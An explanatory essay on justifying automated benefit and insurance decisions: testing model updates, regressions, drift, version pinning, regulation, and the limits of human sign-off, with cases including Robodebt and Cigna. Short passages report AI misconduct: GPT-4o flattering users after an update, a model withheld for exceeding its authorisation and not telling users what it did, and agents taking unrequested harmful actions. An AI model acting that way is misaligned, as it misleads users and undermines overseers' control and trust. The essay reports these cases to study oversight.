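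The government conceded in a Federal Court case in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was invalid. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

The royal commission recommended in 2023 that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It said people should have a clear route to review and a plain explanation of how the process works, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government accepted the case for a framework and began consulting on one in November 2024.

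A separate privacy reform, passed in 2024, takes effect on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make or substantially assist, and what kinds of personal information the programs use. The reform does not require an agency to explain an individual decision or show that the rule behind it is lawful.

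## What happens to the justification when the model changes?

A test result describes the system that staff tested. The benefits office can rely on it for this month's letters only if the system now running is the same in the ways that matter and today's cases resemble those in the test. Either condition can fail even if the office changes nothing.

### What survives each kind of change

For *AI Impermanence*, Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people who build, audit or study AI systems about how those systems change. Some changes were accidental, such as those caused by new hardware or a shift in the outside world. Others came from deliberate updates, or from systems designed to keep learning in use. An office that wants to know which of its old evidence still holds can instead ask whether the change is in the model, in something around it, or in the cases.

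When a model is retrained on recent files or replaced altogether, the office cannot assume that the old error rate still holds. It has to measure the rate again, check where the errors fall, such as among market traders, and reset any confidence threshold that sends doubtful files to a caseworker. It can rerun the test with the same 5,000 files and the caseworkers' agreed answers, unless the supplier has trained the new version on them. It can also still use anything it knows about how often its checkers make mistakes.

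Even if the model stays the same, someone may change its written instructions (the prompt), its settings, the documents it looks up, or the software that turns a scanned payslip into text. Tests of the unchanged parts remain valid, so a new prompt doesn't affect any measurement of how accurately the text-recognition software reads figures. But the office can no longer rely on the error rate measured for the whole system, because the new prompt may affect what the model does with those figures. That rate still applies only if the change comes after the decision, as with a new letterhead.

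Drift can change the error rate even when the software stays the same. Suppose the system gets 1 per cent of ordinary files wrong and 10 per cent of files from people who work through delivery apps. If app workers make up 5 per cent of claimants, the overall error rate is 1.45 per cent. If they grow to 20 per cent of claimants, it rises to 2.8 per cent, although the rate within each group hasn't changed. An office that recorded the two rates separately can recalculate the total without retesting, as long as the files in each group stay much the same. If Parliament changes the rules on savings, some of the caseworkers' agreed answers become wrong, and a system that still reproduces them will make the same errors.

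Drift can be sudden. Brecker and colleagues cite the grocery service Instacart, which used a machine-learning system to suggest replacements for products that had run out. The system's accuracy fell from 93 to 61 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic changed what people bought. They also cite Zillow, an American property company whose pricing model did not keep up with the housing market. Zillow overpaid for houses, lost $304 million and closed its home-buying business in 2021.

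### Why retraining is harder to trace than a rule change

Suppose a rule-based program stops a benefit when a household has savings above £16,000, and the limit rises to £18,000. A programmer changes one number. Only households with savings between the two figures should get a different answer, and the office can list them before the change goes live. In a large program the change can have unexpected effects, for instance if another calculation uses the same number, but a programmer can search for those uses.

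Retraining can change how a learned system handles any kind of file, because the system typically applies the same large set of numerical weights to every file, and training on new payslips adjusts many of those weights at once. If the supplier adds 2,000 app workers' files to improve the results for that group, the new version might misread some pensioners' files. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* cites research showing that extra training data can lower a model's overall accuracy, or its accuracy for the group it already served worst. Even training a model on the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different result.

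People interviewed by Brecker and colleagues in 2022 said that assessors often could not predict which new data would matter and had to work backwards from the changed behaviour. For this reason, organisations often avoided retraining or chose rule-based systems that were easier to follow. Leaving a model alone keeps the old test relevant for longer, but only until the cases it handles start to differ from those it was tested on.

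### The same error rate, but different families

Suppose the supplier retrains the benefits system, and the office runs the old and new versions on the same 600 files. Each version gets six files wrong, so the error rate is 1 per cent both times. But they are not the same six files:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 588 | 6 |
| **Old version wrong** | 6 | 0 |

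Six households would newly get the right decision, and six others would newly get a wrong one. Software engineers call the new errors regressions. At the same rate, a batch of 50,000 would contain about 500 regressions, even though the total number of errors would not have changed. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, so the true number could be from about 200 to 1,100.

A paired test compares two versions file by file. Files that both versions get right, or both get wrong, don't help to show which version is better. If the versions are equally good, each remaining file is as likely to count against one as the other, like a coin toss. Here there were six regressions and six corrections, which gives no reason to prefer either version. If there had been six regressions and no corrections, the office would have had reason to suspect that the new version was worse, because six coin tosses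 all land the same way only about 3 per cent of the time.

Comparing only the two error rates would hide the six families' new errors and any change in the kind of error. If the old version's mistakes were all wrongful renewals and the new version's are all wrongful stops, the update has made things much worse, even at the same error rate. The office should therefore count regressions separately for stops, changes and renewals.

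### What it costs to notice a worse version

Suppose the new version's true error rate is 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The office wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. It uses a two-sided 5 per cent test, so if nothing had changed it would have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the rate had risen or fallen. If it treats the old rate, *p*₀, as known exactly, the number of files it must check to detect a new rate, *p*₁, is about

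*n* = (1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

This comes to about 1,000 files, or about 170 hours of work. If the office has to estimate both rates from separate samples, it needs about 2,300 files for each version, because chance can affect both estimates. Checking all 4,600 would take about 770 hours.

A paired test can save most of that time. The office runs both versions on the same files, and caseworkers decide only the files on which the versions disagree. Where the versions agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the file doesn't affect the difference between their error rates. If the two versions have no errors in common, the office would have to run both on about 2,350 files to get the same power, but caseworkers would need to decide only about 70. They should not see either version's answer before deciding. Because caseworkers never review the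 errors that both versions make, the test measures only the difference between the versions, and the office still needs an ordinary random sample to estimate the total error rate.

The office also needs to know how often the old version's decisions differ between runs on the same files, which it can measure by running that version twice. In Yorke's experiment, two runs with no changes between them differed on an average of 2.78 per cent of labels. With a model like that, a 3 per cent difference between versions might be mostly random variation.

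### Update opacity

A caseworker who has learned that the system often misreads handwritten payslips may check those files first, but an update can make that knowledge out of date. Hatherley calls the underlying problem update opacity. It occurs when even experts cannot tell, by inspecting a system, why the current version answers an input differently from an earlier one. For example, if a doctor enters the same details for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses, the doctor cannot assume that the newer one is better.

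Tools that explain a single output do not solve this, because they describe the current version without comparing it with the old one. Hatherley also cites experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2019) in which updates made people and AI perform worse together until the people learned how the new version behaved.

Hatherley argues that when human experts change their advice without explaining why, people can at least ask them for a reason, and that a single AI system can affect far more decisions than one expert does.

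He considers three remedies designed for updates:

- **Bi-factual explanations** would say why the old version decided one real case one way and the new version decided a similar case another way. Like other explanations added afterwards, they would only approximate the model's workings and might reassure people wrongly.
- **Update cards** would tell users about changes in the model's performance, training data and known limits after each update. They may be too general to help with a particular case, and producing them could be impractical if the system changes every other day.
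- **Update compatibility** means designing the new version to stay right where the old one was right. The compatibility score is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right.

In the office's test, the old version got 594 files right and the new version got 588 of those right, so the score is 99 per cent. Yet the same update would cause about 500 regressions in a full batch. Raising the score can also limit how much an update improves the system. Nobody can calculate the score without agreed right answers, which some fields lack. Doctors, for instance, have no universally accepted test for sepsis. Hatherley concludes that, until better remedies exist, systems simple enough for people to understand may often be the best choice for high-stakes decisions.

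These remedies mainly help people who look at individual outputs. The official who approves the whole batch would be helped more by knowing how many decisions would have been different under last month's version, and how many of those were stops.

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, ask which updates users need to hear about, since people would soon stop reading a notice about every one. They propose choosing a set of measures in advance, recording them when the system goes live, and repeating them after each update. The supplier would then tell users about the update if

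Δ(*m*(*t*₀), *m*(*tᵢ*)) > *ε*

Here *m*(*t*₀) is the set of measurements at the start, *m*(*tᵢ*) is the set after update *i*, Δ is the distance between them and *ε* is the chosen threshold. The simplest distance adds up the size of the change in each measure. If accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.97 and the share of claims stopped rose from 0.03 to 0.05, the distance would be 0.03. With a threshold of 0.02, the supplier would have to notify the office. Comparing each update with the starting point, rather than the previous update, prevents many small changes from adding up unnoticed. A change that takes the system outside its approved limits would require a stronger response, such as restoring the old version.

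They illustrate the rule with an imaginary system that advises hospitals on stroke patients. After the hospitals upgrade their scanners, the supplier retrains the model. Overall accuracy improves slightly, but the system now recommends transferring some elderly patients more often, and more borderline recommendations change. A short notice on the doctor's screen would say that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before, and the doctor could tap it for details.

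The rule can only detect changes that the chosen measures reflect. In the test on 600 files, the two versions had the same accuracy, so a rule based on accuracy alone would give a distance of zero and nobody would be told about the regressions. Even the share of claims stopped could stay the same if different families lost their benefits. The office could fix this by also measuring the percentage of decisions that changed. Ferrario and Hatherley leave the choice of measures and thresholds to each setting, and say that researchers still need to test how different kinds of notice affect how people use these systems.

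### Changes that developers' own tests missed

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and the new version began flattering users and encouraging impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its pre-release tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. None of the release tests specifically measured flattery. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

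OpenAI thinks several changes that each looked beneficial on their own may have combined to cause the problem. Testing each change separately therefore gave poor evidence about the finished model. One of the changes was a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Asking users whether they liked the model was also a poor test, because people enjoy being flattered.

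Outputs can get worse even if the model does not change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the software and servers that ran its Claude models. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 5 August it affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. After a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers, the figure reached 16 per cent in the worst hour of 31 August. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third sometimes ruled out the most likely next piece of text.

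Anthropic had tested its changes and tried them on small groups first, but its tests did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The faults were also unevenly spread, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, that user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. The same people could therefore get repeated bad results even when the average fault rate was low.

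In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes around the models:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. It reversed the change on 7 April after complaints.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made the assistant keep discarding its earlier reasoning once a user had left a session idle for more than an hour. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
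- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal tests had found no decline, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 per cent drop on one measure for two models. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The second change shows that an error in ordinary code can alter how a learned system behaves, even if its weights stay the same. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff and customers had been using different builds of the product, and that one user, Stella Laurenzo, published her own audit of 6,852 session files, in which she found a shift in the assistant's behaviour. A benefits office that keeps detailed logs could likewise check them for changes without waiting for its supplier to admit to one.

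These cases became known because the tests had failed, so they cannot show how often tests succeed. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its internal test results. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the model had improved on "laziness" but was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or telling users what it had done. A single average score might have hidden this mix of gains and failures.

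### Fixing the version

By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing the model's name. It did not announce the April update in advance, because it expected the effects to be subtle. An office that wrote only "GPT-4o" in its approval record would not have recorded which version it had tested.

Suppliers that sell access to models often offer a general name, or alias, which they can redirect to a newer version. An office that relies on a test should instead choose a dated, fixed version, a practice called version pinning.

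Pinning would not have prevented Anthropic's faults of 2025, because they were in the servers, not the models. The office could run the same set of files every day and compare the answers to look for such faults. If a hidden change altered 1 per cent of answers, a set of 300 files would include at least one altered answer about 95 per cent of the time. If the model's answers already vary between runs, staff would have to look for more changes than usual, which requires a larger set.

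Suppose a supplier gives 60 days' notice that it will retire a pinned version. The office has two monthly batches in which to choose a replacement, adapt the prompt, repeat the test and investigate any regressions. It must also run any paired comparison before the old version disappears, unless it has stored the old version's answers to a large set of files. An office that has skipped several updates will face all their effects at once. An office can reduce these problems by testing each new version when it comes out, even without switching to it, and by negotiating a longer notice period.

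### Introducing a new version

In parallel running, the office has both versions process the live batch but sends letters based only on the old version's decisions. If the versions disagreed as often as they did on the 600 test files, they would give different answers on about 1,000 of the 50,000 claims. Caseworkers could read all 1,000 in about 170 hours, which is no more work than checking 1,000 random files. They would find nearly all the regressions, whereas a random check would only estimate how many there were. The office could also correct the old version's mistakes on those files before the letters went out. This would not catch mistakes that both versions made.

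In a staged release, the new version first decides a small random share of real cases. If it handles 2,500 claims and gets 2 per cent wrong, 50 households receive a wrong decision, compared with 1,000 if it decided every claim. Staff would still need to check about 1,000 of the 2,500 claims to have a good chance of noticing that the error rate had doubled from 1 per cent. A smaller first stage therefore limits the harm but doesn't reduce the checking much.

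Each stage also has to last long enough for unusual conditions to arise. The bug in Claude Code appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and a fault in the benefits office's yearly renewals might not show up for months. Anthropic now plans "soak periods" for changes that might reduce the quality of answers, keeping each change under observation before releasing it more widely.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a more formal method for self-driving cars. The maker ties each stage of deployment to a cautious estimate of how likely the cars are to run without failure over a limited future period. Early stages keep the risk small, and the estimate improves as the cars operate safely for longer.

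Monitoring continues after the release. Many tools compare incoming data with the training data and raise an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. Because this doesn't require knowing the right answers, it can be done quickly, and such a tool could detect a new employer's payslip format on the day it arrived. It would miss a change in the savings rules, because the files would look the same even though some of the right answers had changed. Ferrario and Hatherley add that fixed thresholds often work badly when conditions keep shifting. The office therefore needs caseworkers to re-decide a random sample of cases under the current rules.

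### Does the old version's record still count?

The office may have years of audits of the old version and only 300 checked files for the new one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts tests as support for a claim about reliability only if they used the same version of the software. For learned components, using data from earlier versions is "likely to be infeasible", because people cannot explain the models well enough.

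*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to use some of the old evidence. The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a belief about the error rate and revises it as test results arrive. It combines the old system's record with the assessor's confidence that the new system is better. Because an assessor usually cannot state a complete set of beliefs, the method conservatively uses the most pessimistic set that fits the beliefs the assessor does state.

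They warn against reusing the estimate for the old system as the starting belief about the new one, even if the new system is certainly better. Suppose the office thinks the old version's error rate is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 5 per cent. It assumes the same two possibilities for the new version, then checks 300 files and finds no errors. That practically rules out 5 per cent, so the office concludes that the rate is 0.1 per cent.

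But if the old rate was 5 per cent, the update might have reduced it to 1 per cent, which is harder to rule out by testing 300 files. A system with a 1 per cent error rate gets all 300 files right about 5 per cent of the time, compared with about 74 per cent for a system with a 0.1 per cent rate. If the two rates were equally likely before the test, there is still about a 6 per cent chance that the true rate is 1 per cent, so the office should expect about 78 wrong decisions in the next batch, not 50.

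The old record is useful only if the office has good reason to think the new version is no worse. A history of improvements is weak evidence of that. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that reliability can rise over many updates and still fall with a particular one. A forecast based on the trend would not reflect the fall until failures appeared. If the office is only 90 per cent confident that the new version is no worse, even a perfect record for the old version cannot justify more than 90 per cent confidence in the new one. A paired test can give the office stronger evidence.

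*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies similar reasoning when a self-driving car's surroundings change. Weather and traffic data might show that the new conditions include fewer dangerous combinations, such as rain, darkness and heavy traffic, which would support an assumption that the car will be at least as safe as before. A benefits office could argue the same way if its new claimants had simpler finances than its old ones, but not if they brought kinds of documents that the system had never processed.

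### Which changes need a new approval?

Auditors can keep relying on an earlier test of a program that has not changed. French law bars public authorities from basing individual decisions solely on algorithms that revise their own rules without supervision. Regulators of machine-learning systems need to decide which planned updates can go ahead without a completely new approval.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers agree some updates with it in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Ferrario and Hatherley explain that the manufacturer specifies the changes it expects to make and the methods it will use to keep the device safe and effective, and combines this with monitoring in real use. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time, provided it follows the plan.

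The benefits office could adopt the same idea. Its plan might allow the supplier to retrain the system twice a year on new payslip formats. Before seeing the results, the office would set a maximum error rate and a separate limit on wrong stops that the old version would not have made. If a new version failed to stay below both limits, the old one would remain in use. But such a plan can cover only changes that somebody foresaw, and it would not help with an update that the supplier made without telling the office.

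Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A change is substantial if the supplier did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the supplier specified, assessed and documented in advance do not count as substantial.

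Nobody can be sure whether an unplanned update affects compliance until they have tested the updated system. The FRC's trigger for re-certifying a tool after an update has the same problem. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that the legal definition is also too coarse to catch every change that matters to users. The retrained benefits system caused about 500 regressions in a batch, but it might need no new assessment because its error rate was the same as the old system's. An office that wants to limit regressions therefore has to set its own limit.

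Conversely, a change in use may require a new assessment even if the software stays the same. Ferrario and Hatherley give a move from supporting decisions to automating them as one example of a changed purpose. An office may have made that change if it bought a system to advise caseworkers and later started approving its proposals 50,000 at a time.

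## What does the signature add if nobody has looked at the case?

When an office switches from using a system to advise caseworkers to approving its proposals in bulk, the letters may look the same, with an official's name at the bottom. "Humans in the Loop" (Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, 2023) lists nine roles that a person can play in an automated process. Four jobs matter most for a signature on a benefit decision. It may show that somebody has looked for errors, give the decision legal force, make someone responsible for it, and identify whom the claimant can challenge. A caseworker who reads a file and signs one letter can do all four, while an official who approves 50,000 letters with one click can do some of them, depending on what else the office has arranged.

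### Authority, responsibility and someone to challenge

Legal authority is the easiest of the four to provide in bulk. Many decisions take effect only when an authorised person makes them, and courts have long let that person rely on other people's work. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock agents complained that the US Secretary of Agriculture had set their maximum charges without hearing or reading the evidence. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", but accepted that subordinates could collect the evidence and analyse it first. When the dispute returned in 1941, the court held that nobody should have questioned the Secretary about how he reached his decision.

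A court may therefore accept a signature without finding out how much the signer read. But the Secretary's subordinates had considered the evidence. If a learned system processes a benefit file that nobody reads, no subordinate has considered the evidence in it. The office may then need a statute that permits this, such as the British one that lets a computer make benefit decisions under an officer's responsibility.

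An official can fairly be held responsible for releasing a batch if they had time to read the test results, understood them and could have stopped the release. If managers expect the official to approve the batch by five o'clock whatever the results are, the official will be held responsible for a decision they could not change.

Caputo distinguishes two things that outsiders may need to work out about a government decision: the reasons for it and which official or institution is responsible. A name on a letter helps with the second. But an official who never saw the claimant's payslips cannot tell her which one the system misread. She needs somebody who can open the file, listen to her and change the decision, and that need not be the person who signed.

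### How many errors do reviewers catch?

Since the official sees only totals, an agency could have staff look at each proposal, at least briefly, but they may still miss the algorithm's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight. Some restricted decisions made solely by computer, while others required staff to have discretion or to give "meaningful" input. Green found that people generally could not notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, as these policies expected them to. He concluded that the policies create "a false sense of security" and make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems.

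Experience only partly protects reviewers from an AI's mistakes. In "Automation Bias in Mammography" (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists got about 82 per cent of cases right when that rating was correct and about 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

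Training people to use AI doesn't solve the problem either. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model, and the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors. The doctors who received the flawed advice scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others.

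The effort of disagreeing also matters. In "Bias in the Loop" (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who had to correct each suggestion they rejected accepted more of the wrong ones. Paying people for good performance made no consistent difference. A benefits office would create the same incentive to accept if approving a proposal took one click and rejecting it meant filling in a form.

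### What Anthropic found about approvals

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans the assistant presents for its work. The high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. Users may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a sound plan because they would prefer a different one.

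To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. During each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests.

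Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that can replace the requests, and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89 per cent). It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped six that it would have allowed. Anthropic was making auto mode the default when it published these results, so it had an interest in them. The testers worked in a practice environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects. In its announcement, Anthropic did not report how often auto mode blocked harmless commands, which matters because a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

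Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, a model judged that 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random, so users in each mode may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

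A caseworker who spends ten minutes on a file is in a different position from a programmer glancing at a command. But if caseworkers did no better than Anthropic's testers, reading all 50,000 files would take 8,300 hours and catch 136 of the 1,000 errors, or one every 61 hours. Reading only the 1,500 stops would take 250 hours and catch about 41 of the 300 wrong ones, or one about every six hours.

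The problem may grow as organisations use more software agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) review systems in which several agents interact. Their concerns include oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene".

Adding a reviewer can make results worse. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to reduce performance when the AI was better than the people and improve it when the people were better. If an office improves its system but keeps the same reviewers, they may start overturning more right decisions than wrong ones.

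### Why override rates mislead

Offices often report how frequently their reviewers reject the system's proposals. Suppose two caseworkers each review 1,000 proposals, 20 of which are wrong, and each overturns 20:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals overturned | 18 | 2 |
| Right proposals overturned | 2 | 18 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 4 | 36 |

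Caseworkers A and B both override 2 per cent of the system's decisions, which is exactly its error rate. Yet A removes most of the errors, while B leaves nearly twice as many as there would be if nobody had reviewed the files. A caseworker who overturned nothing would look less diligent than B but would leave fewer errors.

A falling override rate is just as hard to interpret, because the system may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped paying attention. A target for overrides would not help, because staff could meet it by overturning decisions arbitrarily. Review times are more useful, but they can only show that a review was inadequate. Nobody can read a benefit file in two seconds, but a caseworker who has a file open for ten minutes may have spent nine of them on the phone.

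### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The office can test its reviewers more directly by planting proposals already known to be right or wrong, as it can with the staff who check its audit samples. To create the wrong ones, it could take files where experienced caseworkers agree the benefit should be renewed, attach proposals to stop it, and mix them in with the month's real stops. A separate team would keep a list of the planted files and make sure no letter went out because of them. Planting 30 wrong proposals a month among the 1,500 stops would give 60 in two months. If reviewers caught 30 of the 60, the office could estimate their catch rate at 50 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 37 to 63 per cent.

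Airports have tested security staff this way for years. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and afterwards tells the screener that the weapon was not real. This measures performance and gives screeners practice at finding something they might otherwise almost never see.

People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In "Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches" (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. An office that tests its staff on a training day, with an error in every second file, will therefore probably overestimate how many errors they catch in ordinary work. The planted errors should also range from obvious to subtle, as real ones do. Staff who know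 that errors are being planted may become more alert, so the measured rate may hold only while the planting continues.

Managers could give the official who approves the batch a similar test by occasionally showing them totals from a batch in which a known fault had wrongly stopped 40 households' benefits. The official would see 1,540 stops instead of 1,500 and would almost certainly approve the batch. Approval would show that the official's check could not detect a fault of that size, however conscientious they were.

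### What Cigna's doctors signed

Cigna's doctors reportedly denied 300,000 payment requests in two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that would have taken them about 100 hours in total. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, and said that 50 requests took about ten seconds. Alan Muney, whose team built the PXDX system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these cases.

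Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, its lawyers say that PXDX sped up approval of covered services and sent mismatched claims to medical directors, who could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its letters gave patients specific reasons and explained how to appeal.

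Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and a blood test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill in a letter signed by a medical director who had denied about 60,000 claims that month. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although he would have needed a test to discover one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. The signature on the first letter identified the doctor responsible for the refusal, but van Terheyden needed two rounds of appeal to reach someone who would overturn it.

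The lawsuit has not established how Cigna's doctors worked. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd had to treat the patients' factual allegations as true at this stage. He made an exception in deciding whether three of the six plaintiffs could sue over PXDX. He ruled that they could not, because a Cigna medical officer had sworn that the company did not use it on their claims and they offered no evidence to the contrary.

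Drozd also dismissed the claim for the unpaid benefits. According to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed*, he let the plaintiffs amend it, but they chose not to. Two claims remain, one that Cigna breached its duty to run the plans according to their terms and one under California's unfair competition law.

By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). On 30 October, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Trial was set for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

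Cigna opposes a class action because, it argues, the reasons for denial differ by service and by claim, so a court cannot decide them all together. The plaintiffs reply that Cigna used the same process to deny everyone's claim without an individual decision. If the claims differ as much as Cigna says, signing the denials in batches is harder to defend.

### Would better audits have justified the denials?

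Suppose Cigna had asked independent doctors to re-decide 600 random PXDX denials from the patients' medical records, and they had disagreed with six. That would be good evidence that about 99 per cent of the denials were medically right. But the audit would not have given any patient the medical director's decision that the plans required. Courthouse News reported that Drozd rejected Cigna's looser reading of the plans as an abuse of discretion.

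As with Robodebt, the audit would also need the right reference standard. Auditors who checked only whether the software applied Cigna's list correctly might have counted van Terheyden's denial as correct, even though the outside doctor who read his record would have considered it an error.

An insurer could rewrite its plans to promise something less than individual review, but it cannot change state law in the same way. California already required a licensed physician or other competent health professional to make denials based on medical necessity, and the plaintiffs rely on that rule. Several states have since passed laws aimed at automated decisions:

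- **California's** Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying care on grounds of medical necessity. A tool that helps with these decisions must consider the patient's own clinical circumstances and may not rely solely on data about a group. Insurers must also periodically review its performance.
- **Texas** has since September 2025 barred companies that review claims from using an automated system to make an adverse decision about medical necessity, even in part.
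- **Arizona** has since July 2026 required a medical director to review each such denial personally. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

California thus requires checks on both the tool and the individual case. But none of these laws sets a minimum review time or requires insurers to measure how many errors their doctors catch. A doctor who had a good reason to trust the software could formally comply while reading very little. State insurance laws also generally do not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover more than half of American workers who get insurance through their jobs.

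Muney argued that reviewing every denial by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors. At five minutes each, 300,000 denials would take 25,000 hours, or the work of about 83 full-time doctors over the two months. Before PXDX, however, Cigna had often paid small claims because reviewing them cost more than paying. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, expecting to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. Former executives put the cost of an ordinary denial at up to a few hundred dollars, so many of these denials would probably not have been worth making if Cigna had fully reviewed each claim. Requiring a doctor to read the file can therefore protect patients even if the doctor catches few errors, because it makes denials expensive.

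### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, while the person who takes the blame protects the technology's reputation. Elish's examples in "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019) include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447.

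In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and criticised Uber for inadequate safety procedures and for not addressing such drivers' tendency to become complacent. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault for watching her phone, but Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly.

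The benefits official is more exposed in one way, because they could not spot a wrong decision about one family even if they paid perfect attention. If the family went to the newspapers, the supplier could say that a human had approved the letter, and managers could point to the official's name. Elish's cases illustrate how blame can shift, but they don't measure how often it does. Much depends on whether the official can hold a batch without having to justify the delay to somebody who only counts letters sent.

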